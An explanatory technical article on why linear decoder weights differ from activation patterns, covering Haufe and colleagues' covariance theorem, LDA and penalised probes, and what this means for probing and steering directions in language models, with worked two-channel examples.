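# Decoder weights and activation patterns as estimates of concept directions

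## What are decoder weights and activation patterns?

A linear decoder predicts a property from a weighted sum of many measurements. Neuroscientists use linear decoders to tell, from a recording of someone's brain, what kind of object the person is looking at. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use them to tell whether a network's internal state differs between, for example, true and false statements. The decoder has one weight for each measurement, but it is often a mistake to infer from a large weight that the property is strongly present in that measurement. The activation pattern is the right guide to this because it records how each measurement changes when the property changes. It can differ from the weights even in which measurements it shows as carrying the property.

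Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) made this case in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, addressing neuroimaging researchers, who commonly interpreted classifier weights as facts about the brain. The distinction now matters for language models too, because researchers both inspect a decoder's weight vector and add it to the model's internal state to change what the model writes.

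### Activations in a brain and in a language model

An activation is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that describes the state of a system for one input. We write x for the activation and d for how many numbers it has.

In a brain recording, the numbers are readings from the measuring channels. In *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) showed twenty volunteers pictures of 48 objects, half of them animate, while 160 sensors around the head recorded the brain's magnetic field (magnetoencephalography, or MEG). Each moment of a trial gives a vector of 160 readings. With electroencephalography (EEG), the channels are electrodes on the scalp, and with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), they are voxels, small blocks of tissue. Haufe and colleagues count any feature computed from the recording as a channel, so readings from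 the same sensor at two different times can be separate channels.

A language model has something comparable, called the hidden state. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and the hidden state is the vector it holds for each token after each layer. This vector is the sum of the vector with which the token entered the model and everything that the blocks up to that layer have added. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the hidden state at the last token of a text as their activation. In the three models they studied, it has several thousand numbers. An important practical difference from the brain is that an experimenter can overwrite a hidden state with any vector and let the model continue from there.

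### How a probe reads a concept

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word "probe" for a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer without changing the network. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many locations, and reported the probes' error. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last, so the image classes become easier to separate with depth. The probes' weights hardly matter for this measurement, but they start to matter when someone inspects them or uses them for something else.

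For a yes/no concept, the probe computes a score

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where w is the vector of weights. Haufe and colleagues call w an extraction filter, or filter for short, since its job is to amplify the signal of interest and suppress everything else. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit w, adds a constant b to the score and passes the result through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means searching for the w and b under which these probabilities agree best with a set of labelled examples. The measure of agreement is the cross-entropy: for each example, take the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, and count the negative of its logarithm as a cost. A probability of 0.99 on the correct label costs about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.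 The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, which means that an optimiser cannot get stuck in a merely local minimum.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) uses a probe to test whether the useful hidden states in a model's step-by-step reasoning differ systematically from the useless ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled the state by whether that run gave the right answer. They trained the probe on equal numbers of both kinds, rescaled every dimension to the same spread, and added a penalty on the squared length of w, which discourages large weights. They scored the states from each question with a probe that was not trained on any of them. Across 25 tasks, the mean AUROC (the chance that a random positive example scores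 above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5) was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

This procedure doesn't require w to resemble the way activations change with the concept. Apart from the penalty, the loss depends only on the scores, so any w that sorts the examples well is good enough.

### Concept directions and steering

A concept direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. The idea rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes this as the assumption that language models encode concepts as linear directions, and that a concept's strength corresponds to how far the activation extends along its direction. If the hypothesis holds, researchers should be able to use the same vector to measure the concept's strength, by computing a score, and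 to change it, by moving the activation along the vector.

Researchers call this movement "steering". *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a version that replaces x with x + αv while the model runs, where v is a vector of length 1 and α sets the size of the push. A successful push toward truthfulness would make the model favour true answers over false ones, but it will usually have other effects too. Sadeghi and Becker measure this side effect as the change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. They compare directions only at an equal side effect, so that no direction scores better just by disturbing the model more.

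*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) obtains v in two ways from the same texts, 50 that show a concept and 50 that lack or oppose it. The first method takes the average activation of the texts that show the concept and subtracts the average of the other 50. The second trains a linear classifier on the same activations and keeps its weight vector. Both results are called steering vectors.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that the classifier can find a direction that separates the groups better than the subtraction does, because it learns from every individual activation while the subtraction uses only the two averages. This is a good reason to prefer the classifier's weights for reading the concept from activations, but not obviously a reason to steer the model with them.

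### Means and covariances

Subtracting the mean of the examples without the concept from the mean of the examples with it gives the mean difference, Δ, which points from the first mean to the second.

Covariance measures how two channels vary together. For each example, we subtract each channel's average from its value and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products over all examples. It is positive when the channels tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when they have no linear relation. The covariance of a channel with itself is its variance. The covariance matrix is a table with d rows and d columns that contains the covariance of every pair of channels.

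The within-class covariance, Σ_W, describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. For instance, true statements differ from one another in topic, length and much else, and so do false ones. The total covariance, Σ, describes how activations vary across all examples, so it also includes the spread between the two group centres, which lies along Δ.

### The forward model and the backward model

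Haufe and colleagues separate two ways of writing down the relation between a concept and the data. A forward model expresses the activation as a result of the concept:

x = a·s + noise.

Here s is a single number, the strength of the concept in that example. The vector a is the activation pattern, or pattern for short. Each entry is the size and direction of one channel's change when s increases by one. The noise term covers everything else in the activation. In a brain recording, it consists of measurement error and every brain process the experimenter is not studying. A distractor is any such unrelated variation. In a language model, distractors include other concepts.

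For a yes/no concept, let s be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The average activation is then a plus the average noise when the concept is present, and just the average noise when it is absent. Subtracting the second from the first gives Δ = a, so the mean difference is the pattern. This holds only if the noise has the same average in both groups. If the positive reviews in a dataset are also longer than the negative ones, Δ will include the effect of length as well as sentiment.

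A backward model runs the other way and computes an estimate of the concept from the activation:

w·x = estimate of s.

A probe is a backward model. When the experimenter knows s from the labels, neuroscientists call the forward model an encoding model and the backward model a decoding model. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) applies these terms to language models, where a decoding probe maps the activation to a property and an encoding probe maps the property to the activation.

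The two models also differ in causal direction. In an experiment on perception, the stimulus causes the brain response, so a decoder that recovers the stimulus goes from effect to cause. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, conclude that such a decoder can reveal what information a brain region contains, and something about its format, but cannot in general be taken as a model of how the brain processes the information.

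Both a and w have one entry per channel, so one can draw either as an arrow in activation space or as a coloured map of the scalp. People start to confuse a with w because the two pictures look like the same kind of thing.

### The heartbeat example

The simplest case in Haufe and colleagues' paper has two channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest s together with a strong heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up the same heartbeat and nothing else:

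x₁ = s + heartbeat
x₂ = heartbeat

When s increases by one, channel 1 increases by one and channel 2 does not change, so the activation pattern is a = (1, 0).

The filter should pass the signal at full strength. The signal reaches only channel 1, so w₁ = 1. The filter should also give zero for the heartbeat, which enters both channels equally, so w₁ + w₂ = 0. Together these give w = (1, −1), which subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 and cancels the heartbeat. Some made-up readings show how well each vector recovers the signal.

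| Signal s | Heartbeat | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score with the filter (1, −1) | Score with the pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The filter recovers s exactly in every row. The pattern's output mostly reflects the heartbeat, and it is much higher in the first row, where the signal is absent, than in the last row, where the signal is present.

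The filter puts as much weight on channel 2 as on channel 1, even though channel 2 contains no signal. Anyone who took the size of the weights as evidence of where the signal is would wrongly conclude that channel 2 contains it. According to Haufe and colleagues, the nonzero weights show only that at least one of the two channels contains the signal. The weight on channel 2 helps a well-trained decoder recover the signal.

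Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate the same situation as the heartbeat example with two fMRI voxels. One is informative, and the other contains only noise that correlates with the noise in its neighbour. The decoder gives the uninformative voxel a substantial negative weight. Haufe and colleagues also describe a case where the measurements come from different times. Suppose a decoder has to detect the brain's response to a stimulus from activity before and after the stimulus appears. Both moments may get large weights because the change between them reveals the response. A careless reader of those weights would conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus appeared. In a language model, the topic of a text could play the same role as the heartbeat for a truthfulness probe.

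### What a surgeon and a brain-computer interface need

The difference between patterns and filters matters in practice. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a surgeon has to decide where to cut without damaging a certain brain function, and so needs to know where that function's signal originates. In the two-channel example, the pattern (1, 0) correctly identifies the tissue under channel 1. A surgeon who relied on the filter would treat the tissue under channel 2 as equally important. With different noise, a channel that does contain the signal may receive a filter weight close to zero, so the surgeon could also overlook tissue that matters.

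By contrast, a brain-computer interface, which lets a paralysed patient communicate by brain activity alone, must estimate the patient's mental state as accurately as possible from each new recording. Its weights don't need a sensible anatomical interpretation. The filter is the right choice here, because an interface that used the pattern would respond mainly to the patient's pulse.

The two vectors also point in very different directions in real language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas multiplied their probes' weights by the covariance of the activations to get the corresponding patterns. The median cosine of the angle between the weights and the patterns was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

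A researcher who reads a concept from a hidden state is in much the same position as the interface engineer. Steering resembles the surgeon's task in that it intervenes, but the match is not exact. The activation pattern describes how the concept itself changes the activation, which seems a natural change to imitate. But the effect of steering also depends on how later layers respond, and neither the forward nor the backward model describes that. Sadeghi and Becker observe that steering methods nevertheless often reuse a probe direction. This leaves open which of the two vectors should count as the concept's direction, and for what use.

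## How does the covariance turn decoder weights into an activation pattern?

The pattern in the heartbeat example was easy to find because we had an equation for each channel. A researcher normally has only the recorded activations and a trained filter. Haufe and colleagues proved that these are enough to compute the filter's pattern. For a single concept, the pattern is the covariance matrix of the activations times the filter, up to scale.

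### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem covers decoders that extract several scores at once. Put K filters next to each other as the columns of a matrix W. The scores for one activation are then

ŝ = Wᵀx,

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix and the hat on ŝ marks the scores as estimates. To keep the algebra short, subtract each channel's average first, so that activations and scores both average zero. Assume also that no score is just a weighted sum of the others. The covariance matrix of the scores, Σ_ŝ, then has an inverse Σ_ŝ⁻¹, the matrix that undoes multiplication by Σ_ŝ.

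The aim is a forward model in terms of the same scores:

x = Aŝ + ε.

Column k of A is the pattern for score k, and ε is the part of the activation that the scores leave unexplained. This equation alone doesn't determine A, because ε can make up for any choice. Haufe and colleagues therefore require ε to be uncorrelated with every score, which means E[εŝᵀ] = 0, where E is the average over examples. Anything in the activation that rises and falls linearly with the scores then has to be in Aŝ. Exactly one matrix meets this condition:

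A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹.

The formula follows from multiplying the forward model by ŝᵀ on the right and averaging over examples. Since ŝᵀ = xᵀW, the left side becomes E[xxᵀ]W, which is ΣW. The right side becomes AΣ_ŝ + E[εŝᵀ], where the last term is zero by the condition. So ΣW = AΣ_ŝ, and multiplying by Σ_ŝ⁻¹ on the right gives the formula. This is the only possible A, and it satisfies the condition because defining ε as x − Aŝ gives E[εŝᵀ] = ΣW − ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹Σ_ŝ = 0.

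The published proof is longer and shows along the way that WᵀA = I, where I is the identity matrix. This means that each filter gives 1 when applied to its own pattern and 0 when applied to the pattern of any other score.

The condition is about the extracted score ŝ, not the true signal s. No dataset can violate it, because any filter, however bad, has a matching forward model. The theorem therefore describes how activations vary with the decoder's output. They vary in the same way with the concept only if the output follows the concept closely.

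### The formula for one concept

With a single filter w, Σ_ŝ is just the variance of the score, and the formula becomes

a = Σw / Var(ŝ), so a ∝ Σw,

where ∝ means "equal up to scale". Entry j of the pattern is the covariance of channel j with the score, divided by the variance of the score. This is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts the channel from the score. Each channel gets its own line, so a channel that merely helps the decoder to cancel noise doesn't get a slope for that service.

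We can check this with the four made-up readings in the heartbeat table. Their covariance matrix has rows (16.25, 16) and (16, 16), and multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0). The score is 0 for two readings and 1 for the other two, so its variance is 0.25, and dividing by this gives a = (1, 0). The heartbeat doesn't contribute to a, even though it accounts for nearly all the variance in both channels.

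Dividing by Var(ŝ) matters only for comparing patterns with one another. Grootswagers and colleagues needed it in their MEG study of animate and inanimate objects, where they trained a separate decoder for each moment after the picture appeared. The rescaled patterns placed the source of the information near the back of the head at 100 milliseconds and near the temporal lobes, at the sides, at 300 milliseconds. The visual system is known to process pictures in this order, which the raw weights showed less clearly.

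According to Haufe and colleagues, a researcher can skip the multiplication and interpret the weights directly only if the channels are uncorrelated, which they hardly ever are in neuroimaging data. Even then, Σ still has the channel variances on its diagonal, so multiplying by it rescales each weight by the variance of its channel. The unmultiplied weights therefore have the right signs and zeros, but their relative sizes are right only if the variances are also equal.

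The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, the standard substitute when a matrix has no inverse, can't recover the activation pattern from the decoder weights because it doesn't use the data. For a single filter w, it gives w/(w·w), which is the same filter rescaled.

### Two groups with the same covariance

For a yes/no concept, the best filter has an explicit formula if the activations in the "yes" and "no" groups each follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance Σ_W. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (Mauri, Cerri and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to predict traits such as a person's age from a brain scan. Its method inverts a forward model with Bayes' rule.

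In a group with mean μ, the logarithm of the probability density at x is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ_W⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant. To decide between the groups, subtract this quantity for the group without the concept from the same quantity for the group with it. The term xᵀΣ_W⁻¹x is identical in both and cancels. What remains is ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹x plus a constant, a weighted sum of the channels with weights

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δ.

This is the filter of linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Under the two assumptions, no classifier makes fewer errors. Δ is the difference between the group means, and multiplying it by Σ_W⁻¹ turns the filter away from directions with large noise.

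Multiplying the filter by Σ_W simply undoes the inverse and returns Δ. But Theorem 1 uses the total covariance Σ, which also includes the spread between the group means. If a fraction p of the examples has the concept,

Σ = Σ_W + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ,

where ΔΔᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is Δᵢ times Δⱼ. Multiplying this by the filter gives

Σw = Δ + p(1 − p)Δ(ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δ) = [1 + p(1 − p)ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δ]Δ.

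The expression in square brackets is a single number, so multiplying the filter by Σ also gives a vector in the direction of Δ, only with a different length. The LDA appendix in Haufe and colleagues can therefore use one symbol for both covariances without changing the direction of the result. *Bayesian Inference of Psychometric Variables From Brain and Behavior* (2026) notes the same thing for a model that uses EEG, where the signal's own contribution to the total covariance affects only the scale of the output.

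This result makes the decoder look unnecessary, since anyone with labels can compute Δ without training anything. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this and show that it holds for any decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, whose pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the label. Such a decoder predicts better than any single channel, but its pattern adds nothing to a channel-by-channel analysis. The transformation is more useful when there are no labels, or when the decoder has a penalty on its weights or a different loss function.

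For filters other than Σ_W⁻¹Δ, the choice of covariance matters. The general relation is

Σw = Σ_Ww + p(1 − p)(w·Δ)Δ.

The product Σw, which uses the total covariance, equals Σ_W w plus a multiple of Δ, so the two products point in different directions whenever the filter separates the group means. Only Σw is the pattern of Theorem 1. The product Σ_W w describes how activations vary with the score among examples with the same label, and none of that variation comes from the concept.

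### A Gaussian example in numbers

Haufe and colleagues give a two-channel example in which these quantities are easy to follow. The groups are equally large, with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so Δ = (3, 0). Channel 2 has the same average in both groups and by itself carries no information about the label. The within-class covariance is

Σ_W = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The inverse of the covariance matrix is [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] divided by 0.063. Multiplying it by Δ gives (0.45, 0.90)/0.063, which is proportional to (1, 2). The best filter therefore puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel as on the informative one.

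The factor of two comes from the noise, which has variance 0.15 in channel 2 and covariance −0.30 between the two channels. The best linear prediction of the noise in channel 1 is therefore −0.30/0.15 = −2 times the noise in channel 2, and adding twice channel 2 cancels this predictable part. The noise variance falls from 1.02 in channel 1 to 0.42 in the score, while the distance between the group means stays at 3. The correlation with the label rises from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92 for the filter. With the threshold at zero, the misclassification rate drops from about 7% to about 1%.

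To get back to the pattern, add the spread between the groups to the covariance. With p = ½ it contributes ¼ × 3² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1, so

Σ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, 2) gives 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67 for channel 1 and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for channel 2. The within-class covariance gives (0.42, 0). Both results point along (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference.

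Researchers who study how to explain classifiers (explainable AI, or XAI) use the term "suppressor variable" for a channel like channel 2, which is unrelated to the label but helps a decoder remove noise. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes a similar problem with two features for a range of correlations, and finds that the pattern always gives the suppressor zero importance. A popular alternative method shuffles one feature across examples and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. It assigns importance to the suppressor when the features are positively correlated, as expected, because the classifier uses the suppressor.

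### Simulated channels and real EEG

With 64 channels and limited data, the covariance is only an estimate, so the algebra no longer guarantees the correct activation pattern. Haufe and colleagues simulated this case on an 8 × 8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise with a random covariance. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each and trained three versions of logistic regression on each: one without a penalty, one with a penalty on the squared weights (L2), and one with a penalty on the absolute weights (L1), which pushes many of them to exactly zero.

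| Estimate | Correlation with the true signal pattern |
|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Filter, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Filter, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Patterns computed from any of the three filters | 0.96–0.99 |

The three filters looked very different, but their patterns were nearly the same. All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. These weights hardly changed from one dataset to the next and would have passed a significance test, so a researcher can't expose a misleading weight by repeating the experiment. The correlation with the label did worse than the covariance because it divides by each channel's spread. The distractor inflated the spread in the upper left corner, which made the signal there look weak.

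The simulated data followed a linear forward model by construction, so the simulation shows that the method works with finite samples, but not that real recordings follow such a model. The EEG analysis in the same paper comes closer to testing whether they do. A volunteer sat relaxed with his eyes closed for five minutes while 59 electrodes recorded his EEG. The data had no labels, so an unsupervised method extracted five components with strong alpha rhythms (oscillations at 8–13 Hz) and gave each a filter and a pattern.

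The true patterns are unknown here, but physics constrains them. Electrical signals blur as they travel through the head and add linearly at the electrodes, so a pattern from one small region should match the field of a single dipole, an idealised point source of current. The best-fitting dipoles matched the five patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 and lay in central and occipital areas, where earlier research had located the alpha rhythms of the motor and visual systems. The dipoles fitted to the filters had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. They were all at the surface of the brain and would have landed in the skull or skin if the search had extended that far.

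Haufe and colleagues also report that the patterns varied much less than the filters across the simulated datasets. They often see the same in practice, even between recordings of one person in one session. The filter has to change when the noise changes, while the way the signal reaches the channels stays the same. A researcher can therefore use the formula in reverse, estimating a pattern from one recording and computing w ∝ Σ⁻¹a with the covariance of a new one to get a filter suited to the new noise.

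### Penalties on the weights

Penalised filters came closer to the truth in the simulation, so we can use the Gaussian example to check whether a stronger penalty makes the transformation unnecessary. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the least-squares filter becomes (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ. The table shows how it changes as λ grows, with each product rescaled so that its first entry is 1.

| Penalty λ | Filter | Correlation of score with label | Σw | Σ_Ww |
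|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0.92 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 0.89 | (1, −0.05) | (1, −0.21) |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.83 | (1, −0.09) | (1, −0.29) |

A penalty turns the filter toward the true pattern (1, 0), but only by weakening the noise cancellation that made the filter a good decoder. Researchers usually choose the penalty that predicts best on held-out data, which leaves much of the cancellation in place. The penalty also adds a small error to the computed pattern. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives LDA without a penalty as the case in which the pattern removes suppressors completely.

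A penalty that sets weights to zero can leave few nonzero weights even when the signal is in many channels. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two voxels that contain the same signal. An L1 penalty may pick either one arbitrarily, so the filter could be (1, 0) or (0, 1), although the pattern is (1, 1). Conversely, the heartbeat filter uses both channels for a signal that is present in only one. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) adds that sparse weights can still highlight suppressors, since the best prediction may require them.

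A researcher with good reason to believe that a signal is confined to a few channels should therefore penalise the pattern, as Haufe and colleagues suggest, by regressing the channels on the score and penalising the slopes. Penalising the filter still makes sense when data are scarce, because it can improve the score, and a better score gives a better pattern.

### What the pattern inherits from the score

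The table shows that a poor decoder can give a misleading pattern. A filter that reads only channel 1 gives the pattern (1, −0.09), which wrongly shows channel 2 as slightly involved. Channel 2 doesn't vary with the label, but it varies with this score because the two channels share noise. The filter (0, 1) reads only channel 2, and its score has no relation to the label. The formula still returns a pattern, (−2, 1), in which the informative channel has the wrong sign. The theorem holds here too, and the pattern correctly describes how the channels vary with a score that is useless for decoding the label.

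Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking the decoder's accuracy on held-out data before interpreting its pattern, and Grootswagers and colleagues give the same advice for MEG. Even when accuracy is high, the pattern can also include a second concept that tends to occur with the first.

Mauri and colleagues call the method highly misleading for a different reason. The pattern depends on the filter only through the scores, so any two decoders with the same output have the same pattern, whichever channels they use. In the example with two identical voxels, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) do use different voxels and share the pattern (1, 1). The pattern therefore can't explain which channels a decoder relies on, and one has to look at the weights for that. But it is still a valid estimate of how activations change with the concept, because (1, 1) correctly shows the signal in both voxels,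 while either filter alone would suggest that it is in only one.

### How often do weights mislead in practice?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that the examples against weights are special cases with weak signals. They took a resting recording with 38 usable channels from electrodes inside an epilepsy patient's skull (electrocorticography, or ECoG). They then simulated an experiment with two conditions by adding an artificial signal to the trials of one, varying the signal's strength and the number of channels that received it. The noise was therefore real, and they knew which channels contained the signal. They trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and a method that favours solutions with few channels, and ranked the channels by weight.

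Channels without any added signal sometimes ranked above channels with it, but only when the signal was weak. They seldom reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and widespread. The cosine similarity between the SVM's weights and the added signal averaged 0.66 for individual time points and 0.84 for whole channels. A channel-by-channel significance test, the usual alternative to reading weights, also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

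The result shows that weights aren't always meaningless, which doesn't contradict the theorem. It probably depends partly on the classifier. In the LDA formula, a stronger signal makes Δ longer without changing the direction of Σ_W⁻¹Δ, so strength alone can't bring the weights closer to the pattern. An SVM, however, is trained to find short weight vectors that separate the groups, and when the groups are far apart compared with the noise, such a vector points in nearly the same direction as Δ.

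It is also hard to know when to rely on the milder conclusion. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say that researchers can't easily tell how strong and widespread the signal in their own data is, and that they did not vary the correlations in the noise. Those correlations give an uninformative channel its weight. They also note that real ECoG signals often appear in only 2 to 20% of channels, whereas the SVM's weights were most faithful for widespread signals.

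Kriegeskorte and Douglas advise interpreting only a decoder's accuracy and whether that accuracy is statistically significant, not the decoder's weights. To locate information, a researcher trains a separate decoder on each brain region, or on a small window that moves across the brain, and maps the accuracies. This works well for finding out whether a region contains information about a concept, even when nobody can interpret the weights. But an accuracy is a single number and gives no direction in activation space, so anyone who wants to change an activation still has to choose a vector.

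## What does a logistic-regression probe on model activations estimate?

Researchers often estimate a concept direction in a language model by training a logistic-regression probe and using its weights as the direction. If the activations with and without the concept follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ_W, the weights converge to the LDA filter Σ_W⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two means. Real activations only roughly meet this condition, and there are usually fewer labelled examples than dimensions, so in practice the weights also depend on the regularization penalty and sometimes on a handful of examples. Δ can be recovered from the probe's predictions under much weaker conditions, but computing it directly is easier.

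### Gaussian groups with a shared covariance

Logistic regression models the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an example has the concept divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds equal the difference between the two groups' log densities plus log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of examples with the concept. The derivation of the LDA filter already gave the difference between the log densities, so

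log-odds = ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹x + constant.

The probe models the log-odds as w·x + b, so it can produce the true probabilities, which minimize the expected cross-entropy. As the number of examples grows, the fitted weights converge to w = Σ_W⁻¹Δ, in length as well as direction. In the two-channel Gaussian example, they converge to (7.1, 14.3), which points along (1, 2). The fraction p affects only b, so an unbalanced dataset doesn't change the direction.

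If the two groups have different covariances, the quadratic terms in the log densities no longer cancel, so the true log-odds are a quadratic function of x. Logistic regression fits the linear function whose probabilities best match the labels, and there is no general formula for its direction.

### What the fitting equations guarantee

Some of this result survives without any assumption about the distribution. Let y be the label, 1 or 0, and q the probability that the probe assigns to the concept. The derivative of an example's cross-entropy with respect to its score is q − y. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to b and to every weight are zero on average, so

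E[q] = E[y] and E[xq] = E[xy].

Multiplying the first equation by E[x] and subtracting it from the second gives Cov(x, q) = Cov(x, y). The right side is the covariance of each activation coordinate with a yes/no label, which works out to p(1 − p) times the difference between the group means. Therefore

Cov(x, q) = p(1 − p)Δ.

This is exact on the training examples if the probe has an intercept b, no penalty and a finite solution, even if the probe is inaccurate. But it involves the covariance of the activations with the probability q, whereas the pattern in Theorem 1 is their covariance with the score w·x. Because q is a nonlinear (sigmoid) function of the score, the two covariances can point in different directions. A made-up dataset of 30 examples shows the difference.

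| Activation | Examples with the concept | Examples without | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.9 |
| (0, 1) | 7 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.7 |

The probe has three parameters and the data contain three distinct activations, so it reproduces the observed fractions exactly, with w = (2.20, 0.85) and b = 0. Channel 2 averages one third in both groups, so the mean difference is Δ = (0.32, 0). The covariance of the activations with the probability is (0.067, 0), which is Δ times p(1 − p) = 0.21. Their covariance with the score is (0.39, −0.06), which is proportional to (1, −0.14) and has a small channel 2 component. Channel 2 therefore varies with the score, as Theorem 1 requires, even though its average is the same in both groups.

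### Least squares

For a least-squares decoder, as mentioned earlier, the pattern itself is the mean difference up to scale. The fitting equations show why: such a decoder predicts the label with the score, so the score takes the place of the probability, and

Σw = Cov(x, y) = p(1 − p)Δ.

Solving for w gives p(1 − p)Σ⁻¹Δ, which points in the same direction as Σ_W⁻¹Δ. Least squares therefore finds the LDA direction even when the groups aren't Gaussian, whereas logistic regression may not.

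### What an L2 penalty changes

Most probes have a penalty on the squared length of w. If we add (λ/2)(w·w) to the average cross-entropy and leave b without a penalty, the fitting equation becomes

Cov(x, q) = p(1 − p)Δ − λw.

With an L2 penalty, the covariance between the activations and the predicted probability differs from the mean difference by λw, a multiple of the filter w. Adding λw back corrects this if λ is on the right scale. In scikit-learn, for example, the user sets a parameter C, and λ is 1/(nC) for n examples. Penalised least squares leaves the same remainder, with Σw in place of the covariance with the probability.

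Rearranging the equation shows what the weights of a penalised probe consist of:

λw = E[(y − q)x].

The weight vector w is proportional to the sum of each example's activation times the probe's error on that example. The errors average to zero, so the total error on examples with the concept is equal in size to the total error on examples without it. w therefore points along a difference between weighted means, where each example is weighted by the size of the probe's error on it. A positive example to which the probe assigns probability 0.6 counts forty times as much as one to which it assigns 0.99. Under a very strong penalty, all probabilities stay near p, so all examples in a group count equally and w points along Δ. Under a weak penalty, w depends mostly on the examples that are hard to classify.

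### From the LDA filter to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker study a family of directions that connects the two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δ.

Penalised least squares produces exactly these directions. A logistic probe with a strong penalty produces approximately the same ones, with λ/(p(1 − p)) in place of λ, because the penalty keeps the scores within a small range, where the sigmoid is nearly linear.

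Each member of the family maximises the ratio of the squared gap between the two groups' mean scores to the sum of the within-group score variance and λ times the squared length of w. At λ = 0 the denominator is just the within-group variance, and the solution is the LDA filter. When λ is very large the length term dominates the denominator, so the solution approaches the direction of Δ, which gives the largest gap for a given length.

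In the two-channel Gaussian example, w_λ is proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30). Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per channel, which is (1.02 + 0.15)/2 = 0.585 in this example.

| λ | Direction | Cosine with Δ | Misclassified examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.15, 0.30) | 0.45 | 1.0% |
| 0.15 | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.71 | 2.3% |
| 0.585 (= τ) | (0.735, 0.30) | 0.93 | 4.7% |
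| 5.85 (= 10τ) | (6.00, 0.30) | 0.999 | 6.6% |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 1 | 6.9% |

λ needs a unit because activations have very different scales in different models. For the layers that Sadeghi and Becker use, τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so the same raw λ could give nearly the mean difference in LLaMA and nearly the unpenalised filter in Gemma. At λ = τ, Σ_W + λI is proportional to an equal mixture of Σ_W and τI, a covariance with variance τ in every direction and no correlations.

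The eigenvectors of Σ_W are perpendicular directions along which the noise is uncorrelated. If the noise along one of them has variance e, the formula multiplies that component of Δ by 1/(e + λ). This factor is close to LDA's 1/e when e is much larger than λ, and close to 1/λ when e is much smaller. The penalty therefore mainly limits how much the filter can rely on directions that look almost noiseless.

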